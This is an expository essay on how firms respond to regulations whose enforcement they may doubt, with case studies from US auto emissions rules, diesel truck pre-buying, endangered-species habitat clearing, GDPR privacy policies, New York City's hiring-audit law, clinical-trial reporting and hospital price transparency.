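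On 5 August 2014, US regulators unexpectedly rejected the living wills of eleven of the world's largest financial institutions. Robertson found the same share price pattern in these eleven as in five large institutions just outside the group. She infers that investors had learned something about the regulators rather than the eleven banks, and that they took the rejection for an empty statement. This is evidence about investors' beliefs on one occasion, and it does not show that banks took more risk as a result.

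### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Much of this theory grew out of American car regulation. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by 1975 and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976 (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, *Innovation and Technology Policy*, 2007). Congress deliberately chose limits that existing technology could not meet, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a report for California's air regulator. The fine was up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation, more than most new cars cost at the time. The EPA could postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, if a company had made good-faith efforts and could show that the technology was not available in time.

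Five companies, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, applied for the extra year in 1972. EPA head William Ruckelshaus refused them all. The American applicants went to court, and in February 1973 the judges sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. Their reasoning was close to Kleit's. They weighed the "grave economic consequences" of wrongly refusing a postponement against the environmental harm of wrongly granting one, and found the first risk greater.

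Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension in April 1973 but set interim limits. The Senate Committee on Public Works printed his decision as *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The national limits were about half the 1974 levels, and he thought most models could meet them without a catalytic converter. For California, which had a tenth of US car sales, he set tighter limits that he expected to require a converter on every new passenger car. General Motors and Ford had proposed special limits for California that would require converters, and he wrote that he was holding them to that proposal.

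In 1977 Congress postponed the limits again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The EPA then let about a third of the petrol cars of 1981 and 1982 emit up to twice the legal amount of carbon monoxide. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that almost all carmakers fitted converters in 1975 and a more advanced type between 1979 and 1981. A manager in 1970 would have been right to doubt the dates, which slipped by five years or more, but wrong to expect the rule to disappear.

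General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. According to Chen and colleagues, Chrysler spent only 10% to 16% as much as those two companies on emissions research, and some people suspected it of deliberately stalling. In *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, Gerard and Lave (2005) suggest that Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe the EPA would enforce the law, given how few options Congress had left the agency. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008) relay this argument in *Regulator credibility*.

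Yet the same lack of options may have made the EPA more believable. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the Clean Air Act with a 1969 federal mandate for airbags. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the comparison, carmakers found the EPA harder to fight because it needed an act of Congress for long delays, whereas the road-safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. In Kleit's terms, the safety agency was known to be a strong executive. The two arguments are compatible, because a law that leaves little between full enforcement and a one-year delay makes relief harder to get but also makes the regulator more afraid to enforce. A firm can reasonably give more weight to either effect.

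Lee and colleagues object that the comparison ignores differences in technology. Airbags and converters may not have been equally difficult to develop, particularly where carmakers and their suppliers had to develop a system together. If so, carmakers could have struggled to meet the airbag mandate even under an agency with no power to delay it.

### Bluff or real difficulty?

When a firm misses a deadline and asks for more time, it usually knows whether it held back or couldn't comply, but the regulator doesn't. Kleit describes earlier work, including Yao's *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988), as assuming that the government can commit itself but is unsure of the firms' costs. Under those assumptions, a firm could gain by looking less capable than it is, even if it fully expected enforcement.

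Several facts from the 1970s suggest that carmakers held back. Chrysler's research spending is the most direct evidence, although the comparison does not adjust for the company's smaller size and limited funds. Carmakers also overestimated the cost of emission controls by more than regulators underestimated it, according to Chen and colleagues. They had warned the EPA that converters would probably cause widespread production stoppages in their first year, yet in 1975 almost all of them fitted converters even to cars sold outside California. The US Department of Justice had also accused the four largest carmakers, in a 1969 lawsuit, of having agreed for sixteen years not to compete on pollution controls, according to The Pop History Dig. The settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. This ban should have made a joint refusal harder to organise, because no firm could be sure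 how far the others had got. It also left what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an "information vacuum" while the EPA was trying to find out what was possible.

Other facts suggest that the difficulty was real. General Motors and Ford also asked for the postponement, after spending heavily. Ford said at the time that it needed 44 to 60 months for a significant design change, and the law left it about 45 before the 1975 models went on sale. Ruckelshaus, who had refused the first applications, gave the risk of breakdowns in mass production as his main reason for introducing converters in stages. General Motors and Ford had also offered to fit converters to all their California models. The two largest firms would have had little reason to propose limits that forced them to install the disputed device if the whole industry had been bluffing.

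Firms also find it hard to keep up a bluff once one of them complies. In his column *I Think I Can’t, I Think I Can’t…*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader pointed out that two small Japanese carmakers, Honda and Toyo Kogyo, had already met the 1975 limits in EPA tests, with engines that needed no converter. But Ruckelshaus noted that nobody seriously claimed such engines could satisfy American demand by 1975, and a government afraid of a car shortage cares whether the industry can build enough compliant cars. The tests still weakened any claim that the limits were impossible, and Ruckelshaus expected sales of these cars to push other makers towards better technology.

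Outside suppliers can also give a regulator evidence, as catalyst makers did for the EPA. They profited only if the agency kept the limits tight, so their bias was the opposite of the carmakers'. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by the suppliers' trade body MECA, credits carmakers and suppliers together with developing the technology.

California had no such supplier when it later tried to force electric cars onto the market. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In 1996 the board dropped the 1998 and 2001 requirements. In return, the companies agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide.

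The companies had lobbied hard against the mandate, and the three American ones had been developing batteries jointly since 1991, so each had a fair idea of the others' progress. General Motors had shown a working electric prototype months before the board adopted the rule. These facts are consistent with the companies holding back, but the evidence for technical difficulty is better than in the 1970s because some of it came from outside the industry. A panel of independent battery experts told the board in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be ready in quantity by 1998. The electric car that General Motors leased to the public from late 1996 ran on lead-acid batteries and had a short range. The mandate also required carmakers to persuade people to choose electric cars, whereas under the Clean Air Act they could fit converters to cars that people already wanted.

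The argument that enforcement becomes too costly is most convincing when the only penalty is a shutdown. A fine that firms can afford keeps factories open and raises money for the treasury, so an executive like the one Kleit describes has less reason to step in. Yet the fuel-economy standards that Kleit wrote about carried an affordable fine of $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a carmaker fell short, and the government still lowered the 1986 standard at the request of General Motors and Ford. Chrysler, which had already spent the money to comply, opposed the change.

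## What do firms do before a rule takes effect?

General Motors and Ford prepared for the 1975 emission limits by doing research that made the rule cheaper to meet, and they tried to shape the rule by proposing special limits for California. Some firms voluntarily do part of what a rule would demand, hoping that the government will then drop the rule. Others rush to do what the rule will restrict while it is still legal.

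A burst of activity before a deadline could therefore mean that firms are preparing to comply or that they are rushing to act before the rule applies. If a rule limits pollution from new trucks, firms that prepare put cleaner trucks on the road early, while firms that rush add dirty ones that the rule may never cover.

### Trucks bought ahead of the 2007 diesel standard

In 2001 the EPA cut the permitted emissions of particles and nitrogen oxides from new heavy trucks by at least 90%, starting with the 2007 model year. The agency expected the new engines to add $3,230 to the price of a truck at first and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. The standard didn't apply to trucks already on the road, so trucking companies could avoid these costs by buying early, and some analysts advised them to.

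Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimate that companies bought 31,164 more trucks ahead of the 2007 standard than they otherwise would have, and that sales then fell by a similar amount. In the working paper version (2017), they used monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015, adjusted for economic output, the oil price, the year and the season. In the seven months before July 2007, which they treat as the date the standard took effect, companies bought 4,452 more trucks a month than these factors would explain. In the seven months afterwards, companies bought 5,226 fewer a month. These changes were large compared with average sales of about 14,400 a month. The difference between the rise and the fall could be due to chance, as one would expect if companies had mostly brought purchases forward.

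The estimate's weakness is its lack of a comparison group. Truck sales in Canada and Mexico are unsuitable because Canada adopted the same standards at the same time and Mexico followed a year later, and American car sales respond differently to oil prices and the economy. Oil prices and the economy were changing quickly around 2007, and any effect they had on truck sales that the adjustment missed could look like a rush to buy before the standards took effect.

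Interested parties have published both lower and higher estimates of early buying. Truckinginfo's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys* reported that the research group ERM, commissioned by three environmental organisations, had found no early buying ahead of any of four standards between 2004 and 2014. NRDC, one of the three, explains in *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards* that ERM compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, a comparison that Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins rejected. The car dealers' association NADA cites a survey figure of 104,077 early purchases, over three times the academic estimate. Part of the gap may arise because the survey figure includes purchases in 2005.

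Evidence from an earlier deadline gives the academic estimate some support. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that North American truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before a previous diesel standard took effect, though they say only that early buying might explain the rise.

Early buying could have either reduced or increased air pollution. Extra trucks push down freight rates, so companies scrap their oldest and dirtiest vehicles sooner. But the early purchases also replace cleaner trucks that companies would have bought later. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) estimate the environmental damage at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck.

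This is good evidence that firms rush to act before a rule takes effect, but the firms in this case had little reason to doubt the rule. The EPA had adopted it six years earlier, and the uncertainty that Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins describe was about the cost and reliability of the new engines.

### Forests cut before the woodpeckers arrived

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage habitat where an endangered species lives, but lets them destroy habitat that the species might move into later. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, examined whether forest owners in North Carolina used this gap to keep out the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to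 $200,000.

Their model is close to the expected-penalty formula. Let *g* be the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land, and *d* the chance that the government then finds them and enforces the law. The owner cuts the trees early if

*g* × *d* × (value of logging later − value of the uses still allowed) > cost of cutting early.

Suppose the timber is worth $100,000, and the land would earn $20,000 from permitted uses such as collecting pine straw. If *g* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.8, cutting early avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × $80,000 = $32,000, so an owner who would lose $10,000 by cutting immature trees still cuts them. If the owner doubts enforcement and puts *d* at 0.2, the expected loss falls to $8,000 and the owner leaves the trees standing. Stronger enforcement therefore leads to more early clearing, even though it protects the birds better once they have arrived.

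Lueck and Michael tested the model on 1,199 privately owned forest plots that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut about a third of the plots between the surveys. The estimated chance that an owner cut a 50-year-old stand was 44.1% with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171, the average in the part of the state where the birds were most common. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that all of them changed slightly.

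The number of colonies within five miles had no statistically significant effect, even though the closest birds should threaten owners most. Lueck and Michael suggest that the law may already have barred some of these owners from logging, which would hide the effect. They estimate that early cutting removed between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of habitat, enough to support 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

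An earlier analysis, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), found that forestry companies responded to the risk but other private owners did not. The 2003 estimates pool the two groups. In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had relaxed its demands. A 1992 draft manual roughly halved the acreage required for each colony, and from 1995 owners could protect an agreed number of birds in exchange for no further restrictions. These changes may have left owners with less to lose from the law and so less reason to cut early, though other conditions may also have changed.

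Property developers seem to behave the same way. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimate that the prospect of habitat restrictions sped up land development by about a year.

Lueck and Michael's findings don't show how landowners act when they doubt enforcement, because they had no data on how the chance of enforcement varied between owners. They treated that chance as constant and measured only the chance that birds would arrive. They also mention a rush that began while a rule was still a proposal. According to a newspaper report they cite, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, and within a few months landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year. Nobody measured how likely those landowners thought the limits were to take effect.

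### Doing just enough to prevent a rule

Firms that expect a rule can also offer the government some of what it wants. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, model two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each firm's manager decides how informative its reports will be, from useless to fully accurate. Without regulation, managers may reveal little, because an accurate report of bad news would send the investor to the other firm. A regulator can impose a minimum standard, but does so only if investors would gain more than the regulation costs.

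Suppose full disclosure is worth 10 to investors and regulation costs 4. If the firms disclose nothing, the regulator steps in. If they voluntarily provide disclosure worth 6, regulation would add only 4 and cost 4, so the regulator has no reason to act and the firms disclose no more. If regulation cost 8, disclosure worth 2 would be enough to prevent it.

The model assumes that everyone knows what the regulator will do. But the same reasoning suggests that firms would offer less if they expected poor enforcement, because a badly enforced rule is worth less to investors, so firms can do less to make it pointless.

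When the investments are fairly safe, the threat of regulation can leave investors better off than regulation itself, because one of the two firms may disclose everything, which is more than it needs to. The more common problem is that each firm wants the other to disclose, since a firm that holds back benefits from its rival's disclosure. If regulation is cheap, the firms can often prevent it only if one discloses more than the other. Voluntary disclosure can then fail even though both firms would have preferred it to regulation.

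Suijs and Wielhouwer do not test the model on data, but they give examples of partial success and of failure. In the early 1990s, US companies reported more about their environmental liabilities when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, threatened to act. The reports were still inadequate, and further regulation followed in 1996. A former head of the commission publicly warned hedge funds in 2007, but they did not become open enough to prevent new laws in the US and Europe.

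### Over-complying to invite a rule

A firm may also exceed the current requirements because it wants stricter ones. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes two firms that use a dirty technology and could switch to a clean one, which one firm can use more cheaply than the other. The government would require the switch if it knew that the cost was low, but at first it expects the cost to be high. By switching before it has to, the more efficient firm can persuade the government that the cost is low.

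One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows why an efficient firm would switch to a clean technology before a rule requires it. Profits are rescaled here so that each firm earns 100 while both are dirty. If the clean technology is cheap, the efficient firm loses nothing by switching alone. Once the government makes its rival switch too, the efficient firm's profit rises to 156 and the rival's falls to 25. If the technology is expensive, switching alone cuts the efficient firm's profit to 56, and a rule would then raise it to 127. The efficient firm gains from the rule in both cases, so the government has no reason to believe a mere claim that the cost is low. Switching early is more convincing because a firm with high costs would have to give up 44 now to gain 27 later.

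That deters bluffing only if the firm doesn't put too much weight on future profits. In the example, if profits under the rule count for more than 1.65 times as much as profits before it, a firm with high costs may also switch early. The government can then impose a rule that costs more than it is worth.

Denicolò suggests that signalling may explain the behaviour of the oil company Arco. It developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s, asked California to base its new standards on it and supported the state's strict 1992 rules, which the industry's association opposed. DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for the refrigerants known as CFCs, left an alliance of CFC producers in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits. Both cases fit the model, but a company also has a simpler reason to lobby for a rule that requires its new product. Denicolò acknowledges that the conditions for signalling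 are restrictive.

A firm may over-comply either to prevent a rule or to bring one about, and what it lobbies for is better evidence of which it wants. Doubt about enforcement should weaken both motives. A firm has little reason to make concessions to avoid a rule it could ignore, and an efficient firm gains nothing from a rule unless its rival has to comply.

### Stated beliefs and the Paris Agreement

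*Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement* (Ramadorai and Zeni, 2023) uses the answers that 446 listed North American firms gave between 2011 and 2017 to a questionnaire from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects environmental data. Each firm reported when it expected climate regulation to affect it, how likely this was (from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain"), and how large the impact would be (from 1 for low to 5 for high).

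Ramadorai and Zeni multiplied likelihood by impact and discounted the result by the firm's cost of capital. Suppose a firm expects an impact of 4 in two years, its answer on likelihood counts as 0.7 and its cost of capital is 8%. Its score is

4 × 0.7 ÷ 1.08² = 2.4.

The score is closer to a measure of the penalty a firm expects than of its belief that the rule will be enforced, because the score can fall when the firm expects a milder rule as well as when it expects no rule. The score was compared with the yearly change in each firm's reported emissions and with any targets the firm had published for future cuts.

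From 2011 to 2015, average scores fell gradually and emissions grew. In December 2015, governments promised to limit global warming in the Paris Agreement. Firms with published targets had already raised their scores in their 2015 answers, while the others had lowered theirs and raised them only in 2016. Over the following year both groups cut their emissions sharply, and the firms with targets cut more, although their beliefs had changed less.

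A simple model in which each firm weighs the cost of cutting emissions against a future carbon tax could not reproduce this jump. Ramadorai and Zeni came closer by assuming that a firm's reputation suffers if it pollutes while others cut back. They also assumed that firms with targets act first, anticipating how the rest will respond. They estimate that the benefit to reputation was worth about 15% of the expected tax. They acknowledge that other explanations, such as managers' bonuses or new technology, might fit as well.

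In June 2017 President Trump announced that the US would leave the agreement. Scores fell sharply, most of all among firms with targets. Emission cuts also shrank, again more among those firms, then recovered in 2019, the last year of the extended data. Using parameters estimated on the earlier years, the model predicted these changes in emissions from the beliefs that firms reported after the announcement. This supports a link between beliefs and emissions, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen the change in beliefs.

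Ramadorai and Zeni also report a median delay of two years after the announcement. They describe it in one place as a delay in when firms expected regulation and in another as a longer horizon for the firms' own plans. The difference matters because a firm can postpone its plans without expecting regulation any later.

The study suggests that firms prepare less when they expect weaker regulation, but it can't establish how much less. The firms volunteered their answers and were not required to have them audited, and the average participant was larger than 95% of listed North American companies. The Paris Agreement also placed its obligations on countries rather than on firms, and it may have changed what investors and customers wanted as well as what regulation firms expected. Some of the cuts may have been meant to influence the rules rather than prepare for them, since firms with published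 targets were more likely than the others to engage with policymakers and to fund work on climate regulation.

### A rush without preparation

Doubt reduces some of these responses more than others. Suppose rushing costs a firm 1 and saves it 5 if the regulator enforces the rule. Rushing is then worthwhile if the firm thinks the probability of enforcement, *q*, is above 0.2. If preparing is worthwhile only above 0.5, as in the earlier example, a firm that puts *q* at 0.3 will rush but not prepare. An announcement that firms only partly believe can therefore leave a regulator worse off than no announcement, at least until enforcement begins.

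The option to rush can also lead firms that take the rule more seriously to rush instead of preparing. In the earlier example, preparing cost 10 and catching up after the deadline cost 20. Suppose that catching up costs only 15 for a firm that rushes, because the rule exempts what it bought early, and that a firm that prepares gains nothing by rushing. The expected costs are then as follows.

| *q* | Prepare | Wait, then catch up | Rush, then catch up |
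| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.70 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 11.5 |

The option to rush raises the belief above which preparing is cheapest from 0.5 to 0.6, so a firm with a belief of 0.55 rushes when it would otherwise have prepared. The threshold rises because existing products are exempt. If the government exempted only what firms had bought before the announcement, rushing would save nothing and the threshold would return to 0.5, provided firms believed that the government would stick to the earlier date.

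The cost of buying early to avoid a rule depends on how far ahead a firm has to act. A company that buys a $100,000 truck one month early pays about $670 in interest at 8% a year. If the engine required by the new standard would have added $7,000 to the price, buying early saves money on average when the chance of enforcement is above about 10%. Buying six months early costs $4,000 in interest, so the chance would have to be above about 57%. Even a widely doubted standard could therefore cause a rush in the last few weeks before it takes effect, mostly by companies that were about to buy anyway. An AI developer with a nearly finished model might face a similar choice before a release rule took effect.

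None of the studies described here tests whether doubt about enforcement leads firms to rush to act before a rule takes effect without preparing to comply with it. The truck buyers had little reason to doubt their rule, and the forest study assumed the same chance of enforcement for every owner. Ramadorai and Zeni measured beliefs, but they tracked each firm's total emissions, which would not show whether it had hurried through polluting investments while postponing cleaner ones. A test would need to measure each firm's belief about enforcement and separately record what it bought early and what it spent on compliance.

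## How many firms comply when no one is punished?

When a rule is in force but the regulator rarely punishes anyone, counting the firms that obey it gives some idea of what firms do when they have little to fear. Researchers have made such counts for privacy policies in Germany, hiring software in New York City, and clinical trials and hospital prices across the US. The counts don't show whether the firms doubted enforcement, because nobody asked them how likely they thought punishment was. Some may have complied because they expected more enforcement than came.

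### German privacy policies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. A firm that collects personal data must tell people certain things, such as its legal basis for using the data and their right to have it erased, and must do so in clear and plain language. A regulator can check the required items against a list, but has no agreed test for plain language.

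Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, model compliance as an inspection game, in which the firm and the regulator choose without seeing each other's choice. The firm can meet the disclosure duty, the readability duty, both or neither. The regulator decides what to inspect, and is more likely to detect a missing disclosure than an unreadable text. A firm caught breaking either duty loses the whole value of its policy.

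Suppose the policy is worth 100 to the firm, and the two duties, disclosure and readable text, cost 30 each to meet. An inspection detects a missing disclosure with probability 0.9 and an unreadable text with probability 0.6. If the regulator can afford to inspect both duties, a firm that only discloses keeps 70 with probability 0.4, or 28 on average. Meeting both duties leaves it with 40 for certain, so it meets both. If each duty cost 40, meeting both would leave the firm with 20 and disclosure alone with 24 on average, so it would disclose but leave the text hard to read.

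Now suppose the regulator can inspect only one duty. It has to choose at random, because firms that knew its choice would meet that duty and ignore the other. If each duty costs 30 to meet, the regulator inspects readability 60% of the time and disclosure 40%. A firm that meets only one duty then escapes detection with probability 0.64 and keeps 44.8 on average, compared with 40 from meeting both. In equilibrium, each firm meets one duty and chooses disclosure 60% of the time. The regulator does best to inspect readability, the vague duty, more often because firms neglect it more. Ganglmair and colleagues expect real authorities to concentrate on disclosure instead, which gives firms that foresee this even less reason to write clearly.

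To test the model, the researchers collected 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted between 2014 and mid-2021. Software sorted the paragraphs into 50 topics. The number of topics in a policy measured its breadth, and a word count, weighted toward topics typical of the information that the GDPR requires, measured the volume of disclosure. The researchers measured readability with the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with short sentences and short words. They added a second index, based on sentence length and the share of long words, because it best matched how people had ranked pairs of passages in about 4,000 comparisons.

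After the GDPR began to apply, policies covered about 63% more topics and contained about 118% more weighted words. (Reading the logarithmic estimates directly as percentages gives about 50% and 80%.) Readability barely changed, worsening by 4% on the Flesch score and improving by 0.4% on the other index.

Privacy policies did not change noticeably in 2016, when the EU adopted the law, but they changed abruptly in the quarter when it began to apply. Firms could probably rewrite one quickly, so they had little to lose by waiting.

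These figures measure changes in privacy policies rather than a compliance rate, since a longer policy may still omit something the law requires. The GDPR also covered every firm in the sample, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The required information may also be hard to express simply, in which case readability could stall even if firms tried to improve it. Ganglmair and colleagues offer evidence against this last explanation. The Flesch score fell by 3.2% in industries where the British privacy regulator had been most active, and where firms presumably expected more attention, compared with 4.5% in industries with no British cases. But the pattern is uneven, because the score fell by 4.8% in industries with a middling number of cases.

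The evidence on better-funded regulators is weaker still. Each of Germany's 16 states has its own data protection authority, and in 2018 their budgets ranged from roughly €5 to more than €40 per firm. Larger budgets had no detectable effect on disclosure, as the model predicts for a duty that most firms already meet. An extra €10 per firm offset about 0.2 percentage points of the 4% fall in the Flesch score, but that estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the other readability index shows no effect. In the same regression, a larger budget is associated with lower readability overall, and the improvement after 2018 offsets only part of that difference.

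### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. An independent auditor has to test the software each year for racial and gender bias. The employer has to post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

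*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, looked for these documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%).

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so these figures are not compliance rates. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. It might therefore cover one employer but not another that ranks applicants with the same program. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

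When the students found nothing posted by an employer, they couldn't tell a breach from an exemption. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this situation. The employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have had the audit done and kept the result to itself. It might also have posted the report where the students couldn't find it, or sent the notice to candidates by email, which the law allows.

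The published audits give some reason to suspect that other employers withheld theirs. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a selection process deserves a closer look if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. For example, if software passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 80%. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that level. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid lower ratios, but publishing one could invite a discrimination claim that costs far more than the fine for not publishing, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. It is also possible that most of the software would have scored above 80% even if every employer had published an audit.

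In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports 32 companies and 17 potential violations, and describes the city's findings as minimal.

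The contrast is real, but it is weaker evidence about the law as a whole than it seems. The 17 problems are unproven, and several could belong to one company. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review does not cover employers that published none. It does suggest that some published audits fall short of the law, for example because the auditor was not independent.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The low number is poor evidence of compliance, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. *Null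 Compliance* says the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thinks it does. Either way, an employer that posted nothing had little reason to expect an inspection.

### Overdue clinical trials

Outsiders can judge much more easily whether the US rule on clinical trials applies. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them) to report results to a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. People disagreed for ten years about which trials the law covered, until a rule that took effect in January 2017 settled the question with criteria that anyone can check against the register. The rule also empowered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. Most registered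 studies remain exempt, including observational studies and the earliest-stage drug trials, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of the trials on time and for 63.8% on time or late. The share reported on time stopped rising in July 2018.

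DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then. They found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the rule. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance without legal action.

Even so, the deadline seems to have affected behaviour. Sponsors submitted many more results as it approached, and the median reporting time was 424 days, only 59 days past the deadline. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds for sponsors with the most registered trials were about twelve times those for sponsors with the fewest. US government bodies did worst, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. Administrative capacity seems to explain this pattern better than fear of punishment, since a government agency has little profit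 to gain from withholding results. But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them, perhaps because some companies had decided not to report.

The researchers checked whether results had appeared on the register, not how good they were. They also relied on sponsors to describe their own trials accurately, although the law makes sponsors responsible for that. It is also unclear how much of the reporting the rule caused. A 2015 study found that only 13.4% of trials reported on time, but it included some that the law didn't cover. Some sponsors would also have reported without the law, because medical ethics requires it.

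Enforcement has become more visible since 2019. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* reports that the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, has sent over 300 letters about possible breaches. The FDA now publishes its notices to sponsors online, and the maximum fine has risen to $14,724 per study per day. Compliance may therefore be higher now than in the 2019 figures.

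### Hospital prices before and after larger fines

US hospitals have had to publish the prices they negotiate with insurers since 1 January 2021. Each hospital must post a machine-readable file of all its prices and offer patients either an online cost estimator or a list of prices for at least 300 common services. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, enforces the rule. It issued its first fines in June 2022, to two hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS announces first penalties under hospital price transparency rule* (2022).

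Kong and Ji (2023), in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again a year later. They counted a hospital as compliant if it had posted a file with its negotiated prices. The share of compliant hospitals rose from 70.4% to 87.7%.

The maximum fine had also risen for hospitals with more than 30 beds. In 2021 it was $300 a day for every hospital. From January 2022 it was $10 per bed per day, but never less than $300 or more than $5,500. A 200-bed hospital therefore faced up to $2,000 a day, and hospitals with 550 and 800 beds both faced up to $5,500. Among hospitals with 31 to 550 beds, compliance rose more at the larger ones. Outside that range, where the fine did not depend on size, size made no clear difference to the rise in compliance. If larger hospitals had improved faster only because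 they had better computer systems, the pattern should have continued outside the range.

Kong and Ji estimate that an extra $500,000 a year in potential fines raised compliance by 2.9 percentage points. The potential fine rose by about $400,000 on average, which explains 13% of the total rise in compliance. By the same estimates, a hospital whose potential fine did not change still became about 15 percentage points more likely to comply.

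Hospitals had had another year to prepare by then. CMS also reported in Health Affairs (2023) that it had sent nearly 500 warnings and over 230 requests for correction plans by January 2023. News of the first fines may have made all hospitals take the rule more seriously, including small ones whose maximum fine had not changed. Comparing hospitals of different sizes can't detect an effect they all share. The 13% therefore measures only the contribution of larger fines, and enforcement as a whole may have contributed more.

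The fines were too small and too rare to explain most of the compliance. They totalled $1.2 million, which averages about $930 across the 1,295 hospitals that had posted no negotiated prices by the end of 2021. The Lown Institute's *What makes hospitals comply with price transparency rules (or not)?* reports that some hospitals said compliance had cost them millions. None of the organisations it describes said fines had much effect on their response, although some wanted to avoid the public shame of appearing on a CMS "naughty list".

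By the end of 2022, 3,841 hospitals in Kong and Ji's sample were complying, and CMS had sent fewer than 500 warnings, so more than 3,300 hospitals published their prices without receiving one. If they had cared only about fines, they could have waited for a warning, since CMS closed nearly 300 cases after hospitals corrected their problems.

The compliance rate depends heavily on what researchers count. Patient Rights Advocate, a campaign group, found only 14.3% of hospitals fully compliant one year after the rule took effect, as Advisory Board (2022) reports. Kong and Ji found 70.4% in a check made within weeks of that one. Part of the gap may be error, because a researcher can easily overlook a file that exists. But Kong and Ji also think some hospitals "quasi-comply" by posting prices that few people will be able to find but that may protect the hospitals from a fine.

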